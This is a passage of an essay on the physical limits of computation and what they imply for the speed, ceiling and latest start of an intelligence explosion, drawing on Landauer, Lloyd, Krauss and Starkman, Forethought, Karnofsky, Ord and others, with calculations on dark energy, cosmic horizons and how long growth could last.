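| Computer | Operations per second | Doublings from today's chip |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chip, one kilowatt | 10^16 | 0 |
| 200 times more efficient chip, one kilowatt | 2 × 10^18 | 8 |
| Chip at the Landauer limit, one kilowatt | 3 × 10^22 | 21 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 80 |
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10^50 | 115 |

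The last two rows of the table overstate the gap by roughly eight doublings, because Lloyd counted single logical steps and an arithmetic operation needs hundreds of them. Even so, the room for improvement depends heavily on reversible computing. Without it, a computer with an ordinary power supply has room for about 21 doublings. If efficiency improved by 30% a year, chips would reach the Landauer limit in 57 years.

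An irreversible chip would probably have to stop short of the Landauer limit. If a device separates 0 from 1 with an energy barrier E, heat flips the bit by accident with probability about e^(−E/kT) at each opportunity. Keeping this probability below 1 in 10^20 requires a barrier of 46 kT, which is 66 times that limit. A chip that lost all of this energy at every erasure would have room for only about 15 doublings.

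Comparing brains with chips is harder because nobody knows how to count a brain's operations. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report on the singularity, the science writer John Horgan multiplied 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons) by ten signals a second to get 10^16 operations a second. Since a brain uses about 20 watts, that figure would make it 50 times more efficient than a present-day chip. With Moravec's estimate of 10^13 operations a second, the chip would be 20 times more efficient than the brain.

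The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that even Horgan's figure of 10^16 was far too low, because genes, hormones and other processes may also perform computation. Landauer's principle limits how much higher the true figure could be. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, which is less than a million times Horgan's figure. The brain could do more only by computing reversibly, which seems implausible in warm, wet tissue.

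By Horgan's estimate, a one-kilowatt computer at the Landauer limit would match three million brains, and one 200 times more efficient than today's chips would match 200 brains. The physical limits therefore don't support the idea of a ceiling just above the human level. Such a ceiling would make one of Chalmers's premises false. Extra computing power may still add little intelligence, as Thorstad argues, but that would not be a limit of physics.

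### Obstacles that engineers meet first

Engineers will meet other obstacles long before Lloyd's limits, which Markov considers "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". By 2014, for example, the insulating layer that controls a transistor was only a few atoms thick, so a few missing atoms could alter how the device behaved. Voltage is another constraint. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, and Markov puts the lowest workable voltage at about 0.2 volts, a fifth of normal practice, so lowering it could cut switching energy by at most a factor of 25. Circuits that run slowly at very low voltages might use 100 times less energy.

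Heat already limits how fast processors can run. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, and manufacturers turned to putting several slower processors on each chip. As transistors shrank further, their power consumption fell more slowly than their size. Chips can therefore hold more transistors than they can run at once without overheating, a problem engineers call dark silicon.

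The distance between processors also limits how fast a computer can work. Suppose a signal can travel only to a neighbouring processor in each step. In t steps, a calculation can then use only the processors within distance t, and there are about t³ of these in three-dimensional space. Each can perform at most t operations, for a total of about t⁴. A calculation with a trillion operations would therefore need at least about 1,000 steps, however many processors were available. On a flat chip, the total is about t³, so the same calculation would need at least about 10,000 steps. Markov credits this result to a 1988 paper by Fisher and considers it one of the few limits that are reasonably close to practice.

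Engineering limits have often turned out to be weaker than they looked. According to a standard formula in optics, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not be able to print features much smaller than 70 nanometres. Manufacturers used this light to make generations of chips named for sizes from 45 down to 14 nanometres, partly by distorting the patterns so that the blurred image came out right. But forecasters have also been too optimistic. They expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz, but speeds stayed at 3 or 4. In 2014, the industry's roadmap projected that Moore's law would last another 10 to 20 years.

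Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that current kinds of chip could become about 200 times more efficient. If efficiency improved by 30% a year, that would take only 20 years. Getting closer to the Landauer limit would then need a different technology, and progress might pause for a long time when the current one stops improving.

### Forethought's estimate of the remaining room

Besides better chips, growth can come from better software and from producing more chips. Forethought also estimated how far these two could go, ignoring regulation, cost and other human constraints.

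| Source of growth | Possible increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 | 40 |
| More efficient chips | 10^6 | 20 |
| More chips, using sunlight that reaches Earth | 10^5 | 17 |
| Further chips, using the Sun's whole output | 10^9 | 30 |

The right-hand column shows each doubling budget, the number of doublings between a starting level and a ceiling. Forethought adds the budgets because efficient software makes every chip more useful. Software alone allows about 40 doublings, software and chip efficiency together allow about 60, and all four sources together allow about 106.

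The software figure is the least certain. Forethought estimates that a human brain performs 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning, and supposes that a future GPT-6 would need 10^29 to train. If each operation were equally useful in both cases, training could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought then adds four to ten more because human learning is far from optimal. For example, people spend little of their lives on focused study, and their brains evolved through blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

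The 10^29 figure is a March 2025 extrapolation from earlier GPT systems. Starting instead from the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 operations, lowers the midpoint to about ten orders of magnitude, or 32 doublings. That still leaves room for a very large explosion, but how much room depends heavily on the computation needed to train a human-level system.

The estimates for chip production also assume extreme growth in energy supply. Using sunlight on Earth would increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, to roughly 60,000 terawatts, a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. AI would then use 10% to 30% of the electricity. People would object to losing the land long before supply grew that much. Physics would permit such growth, but construction would take decades or centuries unless robots could build very quickly.

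### Can computing power become infinite?

A computer of finite size and energy cannot have infinite computing power, at least under the usual physical assumptions about information density and signal speed.

Kurzweil suggests a possible way around the physical limits in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*. If a future civilisation could spread into other universes, its intelligence could eventually exceed any particular finite level. He compares this to a mathematical singularity, but the comparison fails because ordinary exponential growth would also exceed any finite level if it never had to stop. A mathematical singularity exceeds every finite level before a fixed date, and access to other universes would not by itself make that possible.

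### How much a ceiling delays an explosion

A distant ceiling might seem to make an intelligence explosion take longer, since there is further to go. When growth accelerates, however, the extra distance adds almost no time. In Yudkowsky's series, which starts with a two-year doubling and halves the time at each step, n doublings take

4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

Seven doublings take four years minus 11 days, and 21 doublings take four years minus about a minute. The 133 doublings in Lloyd's forty orders of magnitude take four years minus 10^-32 seconds.

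The last figure is unrealistic because, from the 59th doubling onwards, each doubling would take less time than light needs to cross ten centimetres, and no computer could redesign itself that quickly. The table adds a minimum time for each doubling, such as a month to train a new system or a year to build new factories, and shows how many years it would then take to reach the ceiling.

| Doublings before the ceiling | No shortest time | At least a month each | At least a year each | Always two years each |
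|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8 | 14 |
| 21 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 22 | 42 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 41 | 80 |
| 133 | 4.0 | 14.5 | 134 | 266 |

The height of the ceiling makes little difference in the first column but a large difference in the last two. A forecaster estimating how long an explosion would last should therefore find out how short a doubling can be before considering Lloyd's limits. The ceiling does not affect when the first doubling begins, unless it is too low for machines to take over the research.

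### Hawkins's objection

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later co-founded Numenta, which builds computer models of the brain's cortex, thinks resource limits make a singularity impossible. In IEEE Spectrum's report, he argued that exponential growth requires exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, which always run out. He thought self-improving machines would reach the same limits as ordinary progress, only a bit sooner. He accepted that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, but expected "no runaway growth in intelligence".

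He is right that growth must stop, but computing power can grow without more energy. A chip three million times more efficient would do three million times as much work with the same electricity, and better software would do more with the same chip. These improvements are also finite, but by Forethought's estimates, they allow 60 doublings before anyone needs a larger power supply.

Reaching the same limit sooner could also matter a great deal. If computers could double in power 40 more times, ordinary progress at two years per doubling would take 80 years. An accelerating process in which no doubling took less than a month would take under seven. People would have less than a tenth of the time to adjust their laws, jobs and defences to the same machines. Most writers who expect an intelligence explosion mean this kind of speed-up, so Hawkins's objection refutes only the claim that growth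 would continue forever.

Hawkins made a better argument in the same statement, that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, not just on brain size or algorithms. If each new generation of machines needed a year of experience in the real world before it could design the next, 40 doublings would take 41 years instead of four. Thousands of copies can shorten that year by gathering experience at the same time and sharing what they learn, but not when an experiment has to run for a year, such as a test of whether a new material wears out.

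## Limits on all future computation and on how long growth can last

A civilisation with perfect computers could do more computation by building more of them. The total it could ever do depends on the matter and energy it can reach, which the expansion of the universe limits. By one well-known calculation, the limit is about 10^120 bits. Steady doubling would reach even this limit within centuries if the computers could be built fast enough.

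### How much energy a civilisation could collect

Observations since 1998 indicate that the expansion of space is accelerating. Cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy. In the standard theory its density never changes, so as matter thins out, the expansion approaches exponential growth at a constant rate, H. In such a universe, anything farther away than c/H, where c is the speed of light, recedes faster than light, and nothing that happens there can ever affect us. This horizon is about 14 billion light-years away.

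In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculated how much energy a civilisation could collect inside the horizon. They imagined self-copying machines spreading outwards at almost the speed of light. The machines would turn the matter they found into radiation, for example by making tiny black holes that evaporate immediately, and beam the radiation home.

The civilisation could use only matter that is now within half the horizon distance, because its machines have to travel out and the energy has to get back before the expansion carries its source out of reach. This region is an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion also weakens the radiation as it travels, so that on average an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilisation could therefore collect 1/64 of the energy in the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, which is equivalent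 to the mass of some 130 million galaxies like the Milky Way. The calculation assumes that the expansion is already exponential, and a more realistic expansion would roughly double the result.

To convert energy into computation, Krauss and Starkman used the Landauer limit, kT ln 2 for each bit. The lowest practical temperature comes from the horizon itself, which physicists expect to give off extremely faint radiation at

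T = ħH/2πk

or about 2.8 × 10^-30 kelvins. Keeping a computer colder than this would take a constant supply of energy. At this temperature, a bit costs only 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, and dividing the energy by the cost gives

3.5 × 10^67 ÷ 2.6 × 10^-53 ≈ 1.35 × 10^120 bits

Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the computers where the matter is and sending home only their results. This avoids the loss of energy on the journey, but each computer has a limited time before the expansion of the universe prevents its results from reaching home. Matter now a tenth of the way to the horizon could compute for about 31 billion years, and matter a quarter of the way for 15 billion. They estimated that all these computers together could process about a sixth as much as a central computer.

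### Where the 600 years come from

Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They didn't show their calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Going from a single bit to a total of 1.35 × 10^120 bits takes 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months per doubling.

The limit is therefore on the number of doublings, and how long growth can last depends on its rate. Four hundred doublings would last 133 years at four months each, the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon, and about 14,000 years at 2% annual growth, which doubles a quantity every 35 years.

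The budget is also too large, because computers processed their first bit long ago. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd (2002) made a deliberately high estimate of past computation. He assumed a billion computers, each running at a billion cycles a second and performing 100,000 logical operations per cycle, which gives about 10^31 operations over two years. Under Moore's law, about half of all computation had taken place in those two years, so the total for all of history was at most about 2 × 10^31. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* uses about 10^30, which is lower by about four doublings.

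If Lloyd's total has doubled every two years since 2001, it reached about 10^35 in 2026. If each operation counts as one bit, that leaves about 280 doublings. The starting figure is uncertain, but a 1,000-fold error would change the budget by only ten doublings. The table compares this budget with smaller ones from the previous section and shows how many years each would last.

| Budget | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 18 months | Growing 2% a year |
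|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss and Starkman's limit, from a single bit | 400 | 133 | 600 | 14,000 |
| The same limit, from all computation up to 2026 | 280 | 93 | 420 | 9,800 |
| Forethought's four sources of growth, using the Sun's whole output | 106 | 35 | 159 | 3,700 |
| Today's chips to the Landauer limit at room temperature | 21 | 7 | 32 | 740 |

A civilisation's growth rate can also change over time. If the total grew by 2% a year for the next thousand years, that would use up 29 of the 280 doublings, leaving about nine-tenths of them for explosive growth later. If the total then started doubling every four months, the remaining 251 doublings would last another 84 years.

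### Why Moore's law would end much sooner

No civilisation could keep up with Moore's law until it had used the whole budget. The farthest energy takes billions of years to collect, and the universe must cool for far longer before a computer can run at the horizon's temperature. A civilisation that didn't wait would have to use nearby matter and release its waste heat into space at today's temperature of 2.7 kelvins.

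Machines sent out from Earth could travel at most 200 light-years in 200 years. The stars and gas within that distance have roughly 100,000 times the mass of the Sun. Turning all of it into energy would provide enough for about 7 × 10^74 bit erasures, or 132 doublings from the 2026 total, which would take 200 years at 18 months each. Krauss and Starkman's 600 years is therefore a valid upper limit, but if every operation erased a bit, Moore's law would probably have to stop at least four centuries earlier.

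Reversible computing would remove that condition. Krauss and Starkman assumed that a computer uses kT ln 2 of energy for every bit it processes, not only for those it erases. If a computer erased one bit for every billion operations, the same energy would support a billion times as many operations, adding 30 doublings. A perfectly reversible computer would have no such limit on its total number of operations, because it could reuse the same energy. Its memory would still be finite. Krauss and Starkman also got 1.35 × 10^120 when they calculated how many bits the collected energy could store. A machine with a fixed memory and a fixed program must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself.

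Even perfectly reversible computing could not keep Moore's law going forever, because the law requires computers to keep getting faster. Under the Margolus–Levitin limit, computers with 3.5 × 10^67 joules of energy could perform at most 2 × 10^101 operations a second. On Lloyd's assumptions, the world's computers performed about 10^23 operations a second in 2001, and with a doubling every two years, they would perform about 6 × 10^26 now. Reaching the limit from there would take about 250 more doublings, or about 370 years at 18 months each. If machines could use only the matter they could reach in time, the growth could last only about 300 years.

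The estimates assume that engineers can turn whole stars into computers as fast as machines can reach them. Real construction would be slower, so these estimates are still generous.

### The universe's past computation

Lloyd's main result concerned the past. He asked how many operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang, if every bit of its energy had gone into computing. The Margolus–Levitin limit gives the rate, and multiplying by the age of the universe gives the total. For a universe with the density that observations suggest, the answer simplifies to

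operations ≈ (t/t_P)²

where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. Lloyd left out factors such as 2π and arrived at about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, the number of bits rises to 10^120, but this depends on an unfinished theory.

The total is the most computation that matter could have done so far, and also the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history exactly. Lloyd added that anyone who regards the universe as a computer can treat the total as the number of operations it has performed, though he acknowledged that this interpretation is more controversial.

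Krauss and Starkman found it interesting that their limit for the future was so close to Lloyd's for the past. The agreement isn't independent evidence for either number, because both formulas divide a time by the Planck time and square the result. Lloyd used the universe's age and Krauss and Starkman used 1/H, the timescale of the expansion, but the two times are nearly equal at present, at about 14 billion years. The limits also measure different things, since Lloyd counted operations at the maximum speed and Krauss and Starkman counted bits that a computer must use energy to process.

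### What if dark energy changes?

The horizon, the energy within reach and the lowest temperature all depend on dark energy staying constant, which recent measurements have put in doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping the positions of almost 50 million galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. Schilling (2026) explains in *Dark energy could be fading* that DESI's first three years of data suggest that the expansion is still accelerating, but that the acceleration is weakening.

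Cosmologists describe dark energy with a number called w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density stays constant. Above −1, it falls as space expands, and below −1 it rises. To test whether w changes, researchers usually fit the formula

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value and w_a describes how it has changed. Constant dark energy has a w₀ of −1 and a w_a of zero.

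The evidence against constant dark energy has weakened since 2025. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that DESI's results originally favoured changing dark energy at 4.2 standard deviations (σ) when researchers combined them with data on radiation left over from the Big Bang and one large set of exploding stars. Physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery. A reanalysis of those stars, which also used more data on the radiation, lowered the figure to about 3.2σ.

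DESI's researchers have since added measurements of how hydrogen gas absorbs light from very distant quasars. In August, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) reported in *DESI DR2 Results IV* that changing dark energy fits the data better than constant dark energy, at 2.7σ when they include the Big Bang radiation and at 3.2σ when they add exploding stars. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3.2σ preference about once in 700 cases.

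Other analyses find similar evidence that dark energy changes over time. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines the full Dark Energy Survey with DESI and the Big Bang radiation, and describes the 3.0σ result as support for a "weak preference". Camilleri and colleagues combined two large collections of exploding stars and found 3.3σ, with w₀ at −0.86 and w_a at −0.60. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for extra adjustable constants, gave only a weak preference for change. Many of these analyses use the same DESI data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

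Cosmologists disagree about what to conclude. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is "very convinced" by the result, and George Efstathiou of Cambridge, who is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) accepts the measurements and agrees that they may rule out the standard theory, but argues that this would not establish that dark energy itself is changing. That seems the most reasonable reading so far. The Euclid space telescope should provide a further test. Aussel (2026), in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*, gives June 2027 as the release date for the necessary data.

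If the measurements are right, the limit on future computation probably rises. Krauss and Starkman considered the opposite case, in which w stays below −1 and the acceleration keeps increasing. In that case, the limits are much stricter, and the horizon grows warmer with time, so a civilisation should compute early. Distributed computers would do better than a central one, by a factor of up to 10^10 if w were −1.2. But *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) describes fits in which w was below −1 only in the past and is above −1 today.

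With Camilleri and colleagues' constants, the acceleration would end when the distances between galaxies had grown by about 80%, but no data test the formula that far ahead. If the acceleration ended permanently, the horizon would disappear and Krauss and Starkman's limit would no longer apply. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse, in which case the available time would be finite.

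The future expansion rate has little effect on how long growth can last. Krauss and Starkman's total is proportional to 1/H², so if the expansion settled at half the rate they assumed, the total would be four times as large, which would add two doublings, or three years of Moore's law. A rate a thousand times lower would add 20 doublings, or 30 years. The estimates of 200 and 300 years for a civilisation using nearby matter would not change, because dark energy has almost no effect over a few hundred light-years.

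### Can 2% growth last 10,000 years?

Slow growth would also reach physical limits within several thousand years. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, about the recent rate in rich countries. After 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people couldn't get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light. Every atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

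Energy would run short even sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would reach the Sun's entire output after 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy after about 2,500. Faster growth would also shorten the time before the economy reached the limit on atoms, to at most about 250 years if it doubled every year and about 20 if it doubled every month.

Spreading into space doesn't solve the problem, because the amount of matter within reach grows too slowly. The volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows by a fraction 3/t each year, where t is its age in years. This rate falls below 2% a year after 150 years and reaches 0.03% after 10,000 years. Any faster growth would have to come from better use of the same matter.

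Some readers replied that growth could continue through better use of the same matter. Economic value is not a physical quantity, and a good novel needs no more paper than a bad one. There are also vastly more ways to arrange atoms than there are atoms, so people would not run out of new things to make. If value can keep rising without more matter, the number of atoms does not limit growth.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepted that this is conceivable and tried to work out what it would require. Suppose the best second of a person's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10^7 times present annual world output. (Karnofsky wrote 3 × 10^8, but a year has only about 3 × 10^7 seconds.) If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, the total would be 3 × 10^77 times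 present output, which 2% annual growth would reach in about 9,000 years. Another 1,200 years of growth at that rate would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better.

He concluded that an economy of this size would need a complete understanding of what people value and how to arrange matter to provide it. A civilisation with that understanding would probably get close to the limit quickly instead of improving by exactly 2% a year for thousands of years. The trend is only a couple of centuries old, so it gives little reason to expect growth to continue for another hundred centuries.

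Karnofsky's argument is persuasive if growth means that life gets 2% better each year, but weaker for growth as statisticians measure it. They compare each year's output with the previous year's and multiply the changes together, so measured growth could continue for a very long time without anyone believing that life had become 10^70 times better. Karnofsky mentions this possibility and sets it aside. This objection applies much less to computation, because operations and erased bits are physical events. Better software can get more useful work out of each operation, but Forethought estimated that there is room for only about 40 doublings, or 1,400 years of growth at 2%.

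Lower growth rates could last much longer. *This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, accepts that 2% annual growth can't last 8,200 years but points out that small changes in the rate have enormous effects over long periods. The economy would take about 16,000 years to grow by the same factor of 3 × 10^70 at 1%, and 160,000 years at 0.1%. That would give people time to reach other galaxies, although the amount of matter within reach would still grow more slowly than the economy.

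Karnofsky expects the present era of growth to end in one of three ways: growth may gradually stop, a catastrophe may destroy the economy, or growth may accelerate, perhaps because of advanced AI, until it reaches the limits. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he writes that people often respond by asking him to call back in a few thousand years. He answers that this is a very short time compared with the history of humanity or the universe.

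That answer explains why the present is unusual, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is likely in any particular century. Steady growth could continue until the year 5000 without contradicting his argument. Growth could also fade over the next few centuries for lack of people or ideas, long before reaching a physical limit. Most of the 280 doublings would then still be possible, and an intelligence explosion could begin later.

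## How long a later start remains possible

An intelligence explosion could begin at any time while a civilisation that can build computers has somewhere to live and enough energy to run them. Both should remain available for at least a billion years. The civilisation may not last nearly as long, and on some assumptions it is unlikely to last another thousand years.

### From Earth's last plants to the last stars

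The Sun brightens by about 1% every hundred million years, so Earth will eventually become too hot for life. Plants might die sooner for lack of carbon dioxide, because rain removes the gas from the air by dissolving rock, and does so faster on a warmer planet. In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated that plants had about 100 million years left. Ten years later, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised this to at least 900 million.

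In 2024, R. J. Graham, Itay Halevy and Dorian Abbot raised the estimate again, using evidence that the removal of carbon dioxide depends only weakly on temperature. In their model, land plants survive for up to 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until the heat kills them. Animals may have less time, since Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard estimated in 2021 that the air would lose most of its oxygen in about 1.1 billion years.

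These figures apply if nobody acts to keep Earth habitable. Blocking a tenth of the sunlight would offset about a billion years of brightening, and a civilisation with even a few more centuries of technology than ours could probably do that. Computers also don't need plants or oxygen.

The Sun itself has about five billion years of hydrogen burning left. Adams and Laughlin (1996) give a rule for the lifetimes of other stars in *A Dying Universe*, a review of the far future:

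lifetime ≈ 10 billion years ÷ M^α

where M is the star's mass compared with the Sun's and α is 3 to 4 for small stars. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass therefore lasts about ten trillion years.

The Sun may swallow Earth when it swells into a red giant. Friction with the Sun's outer gas would then drag the planet inwards within about 50 years. But the Sun will also lose mass, which weakens its pull and lets the planets drift outwards. In the best-guess calculation that Adams and Laughlin cite, Earth escapes. Klaus-Peter Schröder and Robert Smith allowed for tides in 2008 and concluded that Earth would not escape. Either way, anyone still living in the solar system would need to have moved or protected the planet long before.

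New stars will keep forming for much longer. A typical spiral galaxy has enough gas for 5 to 15 billion years at the present rate, but the rate should fall as the gas runs low. If the rate falls in proportion to the remaining gas, the gas will take ln(10^10), or about 23, times as long to shrink from ten billion solar masses to one solar mass, which is 120 to 350 billion years. Dying stars also return gas to space, and a galaxy can draw in more from outside, so Adams and Laughlin put the end of normal star formation between one trillion and 100 trillion years from now. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future, calls the length of this era "still very, very uncertain".

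| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| Land plants die, if nobody intervenes | 1 to 2 billion |
| The Sun uses up the hydrogen in its core | about 5 billion |
| The smallest stars burn out | about 10 trillion |
| Normal star formation ends | 1 to 100 trillion |

A delay of 1,000 years is at most a millionth of any of these periods. Some energy could still be collected even after the stars burn out. Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

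### What a delay costs

A civilisation that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies, because the expansion of space carries some of them out of range every year. Ord calls the region that a signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach the affectable universe. Its radius is 16.5 billion light-years and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. On a scale that expands along with space, the radius shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

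3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts the yearly loss at about 160 billion stars, enough for one major galaxy. The two figures are compatible, since many galaxies are small. A yearly loss of 160 billion stars is about 5,000 a second, which fits Ord's "thousands of stars every second".

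| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies in our Local Group |

A delay of 1,000 years therefore puts about 3,000 galaxies out of reach, or one in five million. This fraction is almost the same at any spacecraft speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. These figures assume that dark energy stays constant. If the acceleration of the universe's expansion fades far enough, there will be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and a delay will matter even less. If the acceleration strengthens instead, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation would have much less time.

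Ord argues that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of surviving until departure by one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, a 1,000-year wait would be worth the loss of one part in 5 million if it raised that chance by one part in 5 million.

Bostrom had made the general argument in *Astronomical Waste* in 2003. He estimated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the chance for at least a hundred trillion human lives, but a catastrophe that prevented settlement altogether would lose all the lives that could ever exist there. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By Ord's figures, the delay could be about 50 million years, the time in which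 the affectable universe loses 1% of its volume.

Bostrom's argument relies on giving great weight to people who might exist in the future. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive has a much stronger reason to hurry, because an invention that arrives in 1,000 years will not cure anyone who is ill today. The argument compares the loss from a delay with the loss from a catastrophe. It doesn't show that every delay makes a catastrophe less likely, and it counts heavily against any delay that makes one more likely.

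### Would waiting allow more computation?

A civilisation might even gain from waiting, because the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls as space cools. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that space will take about 1.4 trillion years to cool to 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins, the minimum temperature set by the cosmic horizon. A joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today, and the energy in Earth's mass alone could power more computation than the energy in all the matter in the observable universe could now.

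Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have gathered the resources they want and gone to sleep until the universe is colder. This is the aestivation hypothesis, named after the word for sleeping through a hot season.

The gain of 10^30 is a theoretical maximum. At the lowest temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster would need to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to get rid of the heat. Below about 10^-8 kelvins, most memory errors would come from quantum effects rather than heat, so further cooling would help less. Sandberg and colleagues consider a computer at that temperature more realistic. Its gain over one at today's 2.7 kelvins would be a factor of about 270 million.

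In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) deny that a civilisation would have to wait for this gain. They point out that the disorder removed by erasing a bit does not have to go into the background radiation, because the universe is full of systems that haven't reached equilibrium and so could still absorb disorder.

Suppose a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. An engine between them can use the flow of heat to erase bits, moving the disorder into the colder object, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space. If the civilisation keeps both objects insulated, they still contain all their energy afterwards. It can then wait for space to cool and use the temperature difference between the objects and their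 surroundings to erase more bits.

Waiting does help with this second stage. For an object at temperature T_R in surroundings at temperature T, the number of bits a civilisation can erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

Suppose an object and its surroundings start at the same temperature, and the surroundings then cool by a factor of 1,024. Waiting until the end to use the temperature difference gives 1,016 units of erasure. Using it up each time the surroundings halve in temperature gives 0.31 units per halving, or about three units over all ten. Small temperature differences allow very little erasure, so a civilisation that used them as they arose would waste nearly all of the possible gain.

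But Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation would face this choice only after it had taken control of all the matter within reach and brought it to equilibrium. Until then, it could compute without reducing how much it could compute later. It would also have a reason to start early, because stars and other natural processes use up useful differences in temperature whether or not anyone benefits.

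The reply seems right about the present universe. It is less certain how much a civilisation could gain by waiting for the far future, and Bennett and colleagues doubt that the benefit would remain in a more realistic model of an expanding universe. The dispute has little bearing on when an intelligence explosion should begin, because the civilisations in the aestivation hypothesis control whole regions of space before they go to sleep, which presumably requires very advanced machines. A late start would waste little starlight. A star like the Sun radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its ten-billion-year life, or less than a ten-billionth of its mass in 1,000 years.

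### Could thought continue for ever?

If a civilisation could think for ever on a limited supply of energy, there might be no physical limit on how late a singularity could start. In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson concluded that life in an ever-expanding universe could continue indefinitely on a limited supply of energy if it could adapt to lower and lower temperatures according to a scaling law that he assumed.

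In a simplified version of his scheme, a civilisation uses half of its energy in one period of activity and then hibernates until the temperature has halved. It then uses half of the remaining energy, hibernates until the temperature has halved again, and so on. Each period has half as much energy as the last, but each thought also needs half as much, so every period contains the same number of thoughts. The total energy used is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … of the original supply, which never exceeds the whole, while the number of thoughts grows without limit.

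Dyson wrote before astronomers found that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. If dark energy stays constant, the temperature can't fall below 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins, so it could halve only about 100 times from today's value. After that, each new period would contain half as many thoughts as the one before, and all the remaining periods together would add only about as many as a single earlier one. In total, the civilisation would have at most roughly 100 times as many thoughts as in its first period.

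Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that Dyson's scheme would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. They calculated that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy in any expanding universe. A living system also has to get rid of its heat, which may prevent it from running continuously below some temperature. It could hibernate for longer and longer periods, but it would need an alarm clock to wake it, and any alarm clock uses power and eventually fails.

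In their view, reversible computing would not make the scheme work, because a system with finite memory eventually repeats itself. To have new experiences, it would have to observe its surroundings and forget old observations, and both release heat.

Ord is slightly more hopeful. He thinks Dyson's scheme "may just be possible" if dark energy weakened enough for the universe's expansion to stop accelerating permanently, because a civilisation could then use structures that grew without limit. The disagreement bears on whether life could last forever, but even the pessimistic answer allows trillions of years, so it sets no practical limit on when an intelligence explosion could start.

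### Will anyone be left to start one?

Human survival may limit the window much more tightly. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six. By this he meant human extinction or another event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. If the same risk applied to each of the next ten centuries, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be

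(5/6)^10 ≈ 16%

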